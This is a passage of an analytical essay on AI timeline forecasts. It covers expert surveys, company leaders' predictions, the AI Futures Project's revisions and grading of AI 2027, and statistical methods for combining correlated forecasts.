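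AI Impacts' date of 2042 needs a different correction, because respondents answered in December 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and HLMI covers every task, including physical ones. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. If company researchers expect faster progress than academics, as they did in the interviews by Field and colleagues, a sample with more of them would give an earlier date.

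Selection can also work the other way. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that researchers may similarly be more optimistic about AI's potential than other experts. The review also describes a pattern in old predictions, in which people place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The latest medians from AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute all fall in that range, at 18, 24 and 21 years. But AI Impacts' respondents expected a wait of 45 years in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so they have not just repeated the same number.

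A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. The review cites a 2025 question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may work worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular gains from larger training runs.

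### Dates from company leaders

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such systems as running in millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly Anthropic's view.

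In a late 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's prediction testable. He took it to mean that AI could almost fully automate AI research, remote scientific work in most companies and fields, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI clearly could do none of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the prediction as false. Anthropic gave no probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%. His own estimate was 6%.

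His main reason was that the prediction required progress far above trend. To show how far, he compressed the *AI 2027* scenario to 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI would usually complete many-month internal engineering tasks by September 2026, automate research engineering by December and become "powerful" in March 2027. He also thought AI would have to be much more capable before companies saw large research speed-ups, and that breakthroughs big enough to beat the trend happen roughly once a decade.

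The evidence since then is mixed. Greenblatt expected METR's trend to reach 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached both in the spring, and METR's November report suggests that large speed-ups can come before full automation, so his 6% now looks too low. But AI is well behind the schedule that would make Anthropic right. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of real four-to-eight-hour research tasks, when the schedule required success on most tasks lasting months. OpenAI's agents are a stand-in for Anthropic's, which might do better.

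Clark's more recent forecast is less aggressive than Anthropic's official one. In an interview reported by The Decoder in May 2026, he gave about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. That requires more than automated coding, because the AI would also have to choose the experiments. His probability for an automated coder by each date should therefore be at least as high.

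OpenAI has set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but hasn't published a forecast. A company may set a target to motivate its staff or impress investors, and may pursue it while expecting to be late. The date shows that OpenAI's leaders consider 2028 feasible, but readers can't treat it as their median forecast.

Leaders of both companies see unreleased models and internal measurements, which gives them an advantage over outside survey respondents. They also sell the technology and raise money on its prospects. Survey respondents have less to gain from an early date, but most have never used the systems on which they base their forecasts.

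### Outside researchers and sceptics after the November report

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and co-invented a standard method for training chatbots. In November 2026, he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows development, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Superintelligence is far beyond a superhuman coder, so he must put the chance of a superhuman coder by late 2027 above one in three.

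He argues partly from AI's progress in mathematics. He thinks its surge of results in October 2026 surpassed its progress in the field over the previous decade, and he asks what would happen if machine learning advanced the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he considers machine learning messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but expects it to attract more money and attention. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also present AI research as the next field that AI will start to automate, within a year or two.

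The comparison with mathematics is strongest for work that a computer can check. Many proofs are easy to verify, but the results of much AI research are not, so AI research may not follow mathematics as quickly.

Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and advises the US government's AI standards centre. He may therefore know things he cannot publish, though he says he speaks only for himself. His forecast supports his call for a slowdown, which would cost OpenAI money in the short run.

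According to thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano describes a world close to the one he would have described in 2016, apart from the timing. The evidence of 2026 has mainly changed when he expects that world to arrive.

Based on public evidence, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, but he puts the chance of even a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. He also warns against plans that work only if superintelligence arrives that year.

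Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, expects later dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%. Erdil would move to 50% if he saw evidence that was four times as likely if the explosion happens by then as if it doesn't. His median date for full automation is 2040. He also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

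Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, also has a median well after 2027, though for a broader milestone. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The trend in time horizons points to the early part of that range, and AI that improves itself could bring the date forward. He allows for later dates because computing power may become scarce around 2028, and because AI's other weaknesses may be hiding the lack of some ability, such as continuous learning.

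Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised the same concern about learning in October 2025, before the coding agents of 2026, when he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. Yann LeCun went further in September 2026, saying that large language models, the technology behind all the systems discussed here, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has founded a company that is developing an alternative. Also in September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. All three objections concern general intelligence, but an AI could take over a company's programming and still learn poorly from experience or understand little of the physical world.

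Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, because recent gains have depended on rapidly rising spending on computing power. If he is right, extending the 2024 to 2026 trend will give dates that are too early for every milestone, including superhuman coders. METR's tentative finding that Anthropic faces no significant bottleneck covers only the next 12 months, and Ord's slowdown could begin after that.

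## How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can score forecasts of the superhuman coder yet because, as far as the public knows, it does not exist. But forecasters have changed their dates several times since April 2025 and explained why, and many of their predictions about 2025 and 2026 can now be checked. The AI Futures Project has kept the fullest record.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

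During 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later by years, and during 2026 they moved them earlier again. The table gives their medians, mostly from a history the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 and from its later updates. A year on its own means the middle of that year.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Change of milestone or condition | Cause of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
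| April 2025 | TED-AI: 2028 | SC: 2030; TED-AI: 2031 | | |
| May 2025 | | SC: February 2029 and March 2030 | Raw output of his two models, which had given August 2027 and December 2028 | Corrected models |
| July–August 2025 | TED-AI: end of 2029 | TED-AI: 2033 | Back to adjusted forecasts | Kokotajlo: judgment, after a talk with Greenblatt. Lifland: corrected model, and METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
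| November 2025 | TED-AI: 2030 | TED-AI: 2035 | None | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| Turn of 2026 | AC: late 2029; TED-AI: December 2030 | AC: mid-2032; TED-AI: January 2035 | AC replaces SC and is somewhat easier | New model |
| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 | AC: mid-2030 | None | New data and new parameters |
| August 2026 | AC: November 2027; SAR: about the end of 2028 | AC: January 2030 | Dates now assume the fastest technically feasible progress | New methods and parameters |
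| November 2026 | SAR: 2027 | SAR: 2027 | SAR becomes the main milestone and is harder than AC; assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown | New data, mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The entry for Lifland's AC median is uncertain because the December 2025 post put it in mid-2032, but the AI Futures Project later said his April revision started from early 2032.

Several of these changes compare dates for different milestones. Lifland's April 2025 forecast of 2030 was for SC, while his forecast of mid-2030 a year later was for AC, which is easier. Over the same year, his median for TED-AI moved later, from 2031 to about mid-2033. In August 2026 his AC date moved half a year earlier, but the group stopped allowing for deliberate slowdowns at the same time, which may explain part of the change. The November change is larger than it looks, because a SAR must already be an AC.

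The delays of 2025 came mostly from corrected models. With every input at Lifland's median, the simpler April 2025 model gave January 2027 for SC if doublings of the time horizon became easier, and its replacement gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes this five-year delay to four changes:

- AI speeds up research less before SC arrives (about 2 years).
- Computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly (about 1 year).
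- Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour (about 1 year).
- Lifland changed other inputs, mostly for the time horizon (about 1 year). Measured 80% horizons had grown more slowly than he expected, which accounts for 0.6 of that year.

New measurements of AI therefore explain about an eighth of the delay.

New measurements mattered much more in April 2026. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after seeing METR's revised series and results for three new models. He also cut the 80% horizon he required for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. We can estimate how far each change moved his date from Lifland's reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project update. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 delays AC by four months, and raising the required horizon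 from one year to Lifland's 125 years delays it by another 14 months. At those rates, the faster doubling time brought Kokotajlo's date forward by about a year and the lower requirement by three months or a little more. Together they explain most of his 18-month shift.

The group added two years to its forecast because it expected weaker early speed-ups, which now looks like an overcorrection. There were good reasons to correct the old model, but the new one badly underestimated the speed-up that METR's report implied in November 2026. The 2025 scenario came closer, despite the mistakes in the model behind it.

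### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives dated figures for benchmark scores, revenue, data centres and other quantities, so the group can compare the scenario with real events. For each figure, the group estimates a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. For example, if a quantity reaches some level after 12 months in the scenario but after 16 months in reality, the pace is 75%.

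In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence starts 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

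The results varied a great deal from one prediction to another:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | A typical run of the model with SC in March 2027 | 104% of that pace |
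| How much AI speeds up software research | 1.9x by the end of 2026 | Well behind at the end of 2025 |

Measured against the incorrect graph that the forecasters had shared in 2025, the time horizon's pace was only 66%.

The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group first averaged within categories, so that the seven of 15 predictions about computing power would not dominate, and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives after 23 months. It would arrive in summer 2028 at 58% of the scenario's pace and in summer 2027 at 84%.

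In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Some of the increase came from no longer grading the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, or the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The group counted public concern about AI as its biggest error. It also found that the scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been much more accurate than the next one, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects.

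*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from October 2025, had been more favorable. It credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% on SWE-bench Verified, three points short of the prediction and a month late, and concluded that progress was weeks behind the scenario. Commenters replied that the score relied on many parallel attempts at each problem, and that one month is a long delay for a prediction made four or five months ahead. If progress stayed 25% to 33% slower than predicted, events that the scenario places in January 2027 would happen between June and August of that year.

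More seriously, the blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important quantity in the scenario is how much AI speeds up its own development, which the group had scored at only 17%. Averaging that score with the ones for benchmarks and data-centre construction hides how low it is. The forecast depends on AI speeding up research, so a company could hit every construction target without getting any closer to a superhuman coder.

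Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that the low score came mostly from a change in their starting estimate. METR had not yet published its first trial when they wrote the scenario, and afterwards they decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had thought. Suppose they originally put the speed-up at 1.10x and expected 1.20x a year later, but now think it went from 1.02x to 1.12x. It rose by exactly as much as they expected. Measured from the old starting point, though, it rose by only 0.02 of the expected 0.10, a pace of 20%. (Lifland's reply describes progress as "17% slower" than predicted, but a pace of 83% would have put this measure above the average, and the group says it was far below.)

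Their answer explains the number but doesn't resolve the objection to the average. Lifland agreed that the lower starting point was a relevant change of mind. By November 2026, the group judged the same part of the scenario to be five months ahead of schedule. Nobody observes AI's contribution directly. Either it grew extremely fast in nine months, or the estimates are too rough to grade anyone's forecast.

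There were also reasons to expect a pace below 100%. Lifland says the group built the scenario partly by choosing what felt most likely at each step. A step can take only a little less time than its most likely duration but much more, so a chain of such steps will usually finish late. The forecasters' medians were also later than the scenario. Lifland's April 2025 median for SC was mid-2030, which was 63 months away, compared with 23 months in the scenario. That implies a pace of 37%. The actual pace of 65% was faster than his forecast implied, even though his published dates had been moving later.

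### Other forecasters' errors

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, took part in a survey about the coming year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
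| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue error was the largest in practical terms. The survey gave an already outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even from the correct $6.4 billion, the usual assumption of 2x to 3x growth would have produced at most $19 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8x. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had also forecast benchmark scores somewhat too high and revenue much too low.

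The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, by contrast, underestimated benchmarks. Their LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2030 came true shortly after the survey closed.

Greenblatt also underestimated AI progress. In a piece Redwood Research published in the spring of 2026, he explained why he had raised his probability of full AI research automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had expected progress in 2026 to be slower than in 2025, and had underestimated how well AI would do on software that is easy to check. He also warned that his probabilities were unstable, since he had moved towards later dates in the week before publication just by thinking more about the question.

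According to thezvi, METR's staff did not expect substantial acceleration before they studied Anthropic's data, so their expectations are less likely to explain why they found it. Their surprise also means that people who measure AI professionally failed to anticipate one of the year's most important results.

Forecasts that rest on computing power have a longer history. The AI Futures Project lists several:

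- In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.
- Ray Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999.
- Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution.
- Tom Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI. With later data on computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

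The group thinks this approach has a surprisingly good record compared with other forecasts of the time. But Moravec's forecast of 2010 is the only one of these whose date has passed, and it was wrong.

### What the revisions show about skill

Good forecasters should not expect their next revision to raise or lower their estimate on average. Someone who gives AC a 30% chance by the end of 2028, but expects that figure to be higher on average next year, should raise it now. Forecasts can still move in the same direction many times in a row. Suppose next year's news has a one-in-four chance of raising the figure to 75%, and otherwise lowers it to 15%. The average is still 30%, but the forecaster will usually lower the estimate.

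The rule applies to the chance of arrival by a fixed date. Medians can drift even when no one has made a mistake, and they move later whenever time passes without the event. Greenblatt described his own dates moving earlier. Growth on easily checked tasks became superexponential sooner than he expected, but he says his dates would have moved earlier even if it had happened on time. Much of his expected wait came from the chance that some factor would take very long, and each factor that arrives on schedule removes some of that chance.

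Some of the revisions look predictable. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information favouring earlier dates and expected his next update to be in that direction. He kept his median at the model's estimate, partly out of caution, then moved it a year and a half earlier the following April. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. This hints that he reacted too slowly to new evidence, but it is far from proof. He says he discounted short timelines in 2021 because he thought the AI safety community attracted people who held them.

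Lifland's allowance for unknown errors has had mixed results. In April 2025 he set his SC median later than his models suggested, and by December he was glad he had. He then adjusted the new model's AC date in the same way, from late 2030 to mid-2032. His November 2026 forecast implies that this second adjustment was in the wrong direction.

His intervals have not steadily narrowed either. In April 2025, his interval for SC ran from 2026 to after 2050. His interval for AC ran from mid-2027 to 2085 in December 2025, and from June 2027 to October 2070 in August 2026. When asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could grow if the dates move later.

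Accuracy about the next year's benchmarks may be weak evidence of who is right in the long run. In the survey that Epoch AI graded, people who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. One sceptic in the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027* broadly accepted the scenario up to the start of 2027, when AI takes over its own development. If believers gave a 2025 result a 50% chance and sceptics gave it 45%, seeing that result should multiply the odds that the believers are right by only about 1.1. How much AI speeds up research is a better test, because the two sides expect different speed-ups before the milestone arrives. METR's November estimate is evidence for large early speed-ups, but it comes from a single company.

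In 2021, when his median for AGI was about 2029, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario covering five years. Scott Alexander judged on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right. The exceptions included AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy and American limits on chip exports to China, both of which came in 2022, years before Kokotajlo expected. Alexander is also a co-author of *AI 2027*, so he is not an independent judge.

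Even the arrival of an automated coder may not settle who was right. A reader of the AI Futures Project's April update objected that no company will ever actually choose between dismissing all its engineers and giving up AI for coding. Losing the engineers might be catastrophic at first, then a serious setback, and finally no loss. The group acknowledged the weakness and said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. If two years separate the setback from the point where the engineers aren't needed, forecasters who said 2028 and 2030 could both claim to have been right.

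## Combining forecasts that disagree

No forecaster yet has a record good enough to justify ignoring all the others, so a reader who wants one estimate has to combine several. The usual way is to pick a date and average the probabilities that forecasters give to arrival by then. *Probability forecasts and their combination* (Winkler, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) lists two difficulties that matter a great deal for superhuman coders. Forecasters may be badly calibrated, so that events they call 70% likely happen much more or less than 70% of the time, and their forecasts may depend on one another.

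### Converting forecasts to the same question

Averaging forecasts only makes sense if they all predict the same thing under the same conditions. Differences in conditions are the easiest to adjust for. If a forecast gives the probability of superhuman coders arriving by a certain date assuming no slowdown, the reader can multiply that probability by the chance of no slowdown, as long as a slowdown would rule out arrival by that date.

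Converting a forecast for one milestone into a forecast for another requires guessing the time between them, so it is sometimes safer to use the forecast only as a bound. A SAR must already be an AC, so anyone who gives a SAR a 40% chance of arriving by some date must give an AC at least a 40% chance by then. Including that 40% unchanged in a pool of AC forecasts would probably make the pooled probability too low.

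The three all-things-considered forecasts from April 2025 need no conversion because they were made in the same month, predict when the superhuman coder will arrive, and allow for events outside the models.

### Averaging probabilities at fixed dates

Lifland and Jurkovic give only a median and an 80% interval for each forecaster, so the rest of each curve is a guess. Lognormal curves fit roughly, with a median of mid-2028 and a log standard deviation of 1.0 for Jurkovic, mid-2030 and 1.2 for Lifland, and mid-2033 and 1.0 for FutureSearch. These fits are illustrative. For example, Jurkovic's curve reaches 90% around the start of 2037, but his published interval ended in 2040.

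The end of 2027 was 2.75 years away. If m is a forecaster's median wait in years and s is the log standard deviation, the chance of arrival by then is Φ(ln(2.75/m)/s). Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For Lifland, ln(2.75/5.25)/1.2 is −0.54, which gives a 30% chance.

| Forecaster | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 43% | 72% |
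| Lifland | 30% | 53% |
| FutureSearch | 14% | 36% |
| Average | 29% | 54% |

The averaged curve has its median in mid-2030 and an 80% interval from mid-2026 to 2047. Averaging the three median years gives a similar date, late 2030, but only because the medians are fairly close together. If FutureSearch's median had been mid-2100, the average of the medians would be 2053. The averaged curve would have moved much less, to a median in 2033 and a 24% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027. Averaging curves also works for a forecaster who thinks the milestone will probably never arrive, because that forecaster still has a probability for each date despite having no median year.

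A more careful way to average dates is to average the three forecasts' 10th percentiles, then their medians, and so on for each probability level. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) shows that this always gives a narrower curve than averaging probabilities, with the same mean. The method also gave better forecasts of economic growth and inflation. For the April 2025 forecasts, it gives a 25% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 and a 51% chance by the end of 2030.

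However, narrower curves can be overconfident. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examined 49 studies of expert judgment, and in 28 of them a standard statistical test would reject the claim that the averaged quantiles were accurate. Economists forecast growth and inflation repeatedly and can learn from their errors, but nobody has had such practice with superhuman coders, so averaging probabilities seems safer.

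*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the middle probability at each date instead of the mean. With these three forecasts, the result is Lifland's curve. The method is better calibrated than the mean when experts are independent and individually well calibrated, but there is little reason to assume either here.

The weights matter at least as much as the method. The next table shows what happens if one forecaster counts twice.

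| Weights | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 29% | 54% | mid-2030 |
| Jurkovic double | 32% | 58% | late 2029 |
| Lifland double | 29% | 53% | mid-2030 |
| FutureSearch double | 25% | 49% | early 2031 |

Even equal weighting requires choosing whether to weight forecasts or people equally, because FutureSearch's forecast combined the views of three people. Giving each person the same weight would lower the results to 23% and 46%. But the three worked at the same start-up, so their views probably should not count as three independent forecasts.

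### Averaging log-odds

The main alternative to averaging probabilities is averaging log-odds. An event's log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the method's appeal. If experts start from the same prior probability, each piece of evidence adds or subtracts some amount of log-odds, so averaging the log-odds gives the view of an imaginary expert who received evidence of average strength.

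For the April 2025 forecasts, this gives 27% instead of 29% by the end of 2027, and the same 54% by the end of 2030. The methods differ much more when one forecast is extreme. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), forecasts of 0.1% and 50% combine to about 3%, whereas the plain average is 25%.

If a sceptic joined the April 2025 pool and gave a superhuman coder a one-in-a-million chance by the end of 2027, the plain average would fall to 22% and the log-odds average to 1.5%. If the sceptic said one in a thousand instead, the plain average would barely change, but the log-odds average would be 8%. Someone who averages log-odds therefore has to trust that the sceptic can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

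*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average. One of its arguments is that log-odds averages may not sum to 100%. Averaging the log-odds of the April 2025 forecasts separately for each period gives 27% for arrival by the end of 2027, 25% for 2028 to 2030 and 46% for later or never, a total of 98%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 depends on how one divides the later years.

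The post's other main argument is that the plain average is right when one of several experts or models is correct and nobody knows which. This describes much of the dispute about superhuman coders. The length of tasks that AI can finish may or may not grow superexponentially, and a forecast halfway between could be wrong either way. The AI Futures Project combined its three methods of dating the automated coder in a weighted mixture, which is a plain average with unequal weights.

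Log-odds have done well on real questions, though, and a reader of the post offered a simulation that helps explain why. The simulated experts all follow the same developing story but stop following it at different, unknown times. Those who have seen more of it tend to give more extreme probabilities, so a method that gives extreme views more influence does better. This could apply to AI forecasters if some have seen newer models than others.

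Both averages can also be too close to 50%. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two experts with independent evidence each lower it to 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the event, so together it is 9 to 1 against, which makes the probability 10%. Both averages give 25%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) reports that the plain average is typically not extreme enough, and some researchers correct this by "extremizing", or pushing the result towards 0% or 100%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that a small push is more likely to help than to hurt.

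Pushing the average far from 50% would be a mistake here. Doubling the averaged log-odds of the April 2025 forecasts gives 12% by the end of 2027 and 58% by the end of 2030. That puts 46% on 2028 through 2030, although none of the forecasters gave those years more than 28%. Such confidence would make sense only if the three forecasters had used separate evidence.

### Why five forecasts can count as little more than one

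The three forecasts relied on overlapping evidence. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same simulation, the same starting measurement from METR and the same estimate of how fast it was growing. FutureSearch put its own numbers into one of their models and used Lifland's range of dates for mastery of RE-Bench. If METR's tasks were misleading, all three forecasts would tend to err in the same direction.

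A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and any two of those errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance for one forecaster. With k independent forecasters it would be 1/k times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

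With five forecasters and a correlation of 0.7, that is 5/3.8, or about 1.3.

| Correlation | 3 forecasters | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.27 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the limits on what dependent sources can add "remarkably low". If each pair of forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, then however many one consults, together they provide no more information than 1/ρ independent forecasters would. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same limit with a different model.

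Nobody has measured the correlation between forecasters of superhuman coders, so 0.7 is an assumption. It would be correct if 70% of the variance in each forecaster's error came from something they all shared. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collect figures from other fields. The average correlation was 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who predicted its advertising, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between judgments, not errors, and good experts will agree partly because they are right. Still, the figures make 0.7 look plausible for a small group of people who read the same reports.

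Deference makes the problem worse. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that when people see one another's predictions, their answers become more correlated and the group can become less accurate. Suppose Anna moves halfway from her own estimate to the average of Ben's and Carla's. In the average of all three forecasts, Anna's original view then gets a sixth of the weight, and Ben's and Carla's get five-twelfths each. Anna's forecast may well be better after the change, but the pool contains less information.

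In August 2026, Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time for coding uplift, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, which moved AC six months later in his simple uplift calculation. Anyone pooling his forecast with theirs would do better to use the view he held before he deferred.

The plain average of probabilities is fairly safe when forecasters share evidence, because it does not narrow just because more of them agree. The danger is treating their agreement as confirmation. Averaging five estimates reduces the typical error by 55% if their errors are independent, but by only 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.7. In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, every author said a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Their agreement shows that several informed people read the report the same way, but it does not count as several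 separate pieces of evidence about the date.

Broomell and Budescu also report that adding someone whose errors are different can help more than adding the most accurate person available. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is 1. Averaging with an equally good colleague reduces it to 0.97 if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging with an outsider whose typical error is 1.3 reduces it to 0.82 if their errors are independent. A somewhat worse forecaster who does not rely on METR could therefore improve the pool more than another member of the same circle.

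### Grounds for unequal weights

The most obvious basis for weighting forecasters is their track record. TU Delft's *Averaging quantiles* explains that the Classical Model, a well-known method for combining expert judgments, averages experts' probability distributions and favours weights based on performance. But it is hard to find questions that test the right skill. Many forecasts of benchmark scores can now be checked, but people who expect very different dates for superhuman coders have done about equally well on them.

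The passage of time provides a small test of the forecasts. The illustrative curves put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of October 2026 at 24% for Jurkovic and 5% for FutureSearch. As far as is publicly known, none had arrived by then. That outcome was 95% likely on FutureSearch's curve and 76% on Jurkovic's, so it favours FutureSearch by a factor of only 1.24. Equal starting weights become 30% for Jurkovic, 33% for Lifland and 37% for FutureSearch after the update. The pooled chance of arrival by the end of 2027 falls from 29% to 16%.

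That 16% reflects only the fact that the milestone had not arrived. It leaves out the coding agents of 2026 and METR's evidence of acceleration, both of which favour earlier dates. An old pool is therefore a poor substitute for new forecasts, even after this correction.

Forecasts from people with relevant private data deserve extra weight. Anthropic's staff, for example, know how well its unreleased models do on real work, and outsiders don't. But staff know less about how hard the remaining work will be, and forecasts from ten colleagues who have seen the same internal charts should count for little more than one. The advantage mostly disappears once a company or an outside evaluator publishes the data.

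A forecaster's financial interest is more a reason to correct the forecast than to give it less weight. If a company's leader gives a 60% chance of superhuman coders by some date, and the reader thinks commercial motives have added 15 points, halving the forecast's weight still leaves an inflated number in the pool. Treating it as 45% and giving it normal weight corrects the bias and keeps whatever the leader knows. But the size of the bias, and even its direction, is hard to know. Erdil co-founded a start-up that aims to automate work, yet he expects later dates than most of the forecasters discussed here.

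Forecasts with explicit reasoning deserve somewhat more weight, especially after critics have had time to check them, because others can find mistakes and replace assumptions they reject. Lifland and Jurkovic published their code, which let a critic find an error that had moved the median by nine months. A reader can also change the required time horizon in the model and get a new date, which is impossible with a bare "2030". Explicit reasoning doesn't make a forecast accurate, however. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast relied substantially on intuition, despite its many tables and simulations.

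Self-selection affects the whole pool of forecasters. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to spend years forecasting it, so a survey of timelines specialists would give early dates even if the evidence were neutral. Sceptics select themselves too, since researchers who doubt the current approach have less reason to join the companies pursuing it. Looking at how people changed their minds after a new result partly corrects for this. If both groups move in the same direction, selection cannot easily explain the shift.

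### Specialists, generalists and AI forecasters

Superforecasters have strong records across many subjects, which would normally justify giving their forecasts a high weight, but they have done worse on AI. Astral Codex Ten argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

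In the generalists' defence, the post also notes that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a forecaster who underestimates the overall trend will miss many questions at once. By the formula for correlated forecasters, 20 misses with a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.4 independent ones. On this view, the generalists made one large mistake between 2022 and 2026, and there is no reason to expect their next mistake to be in the same direction.

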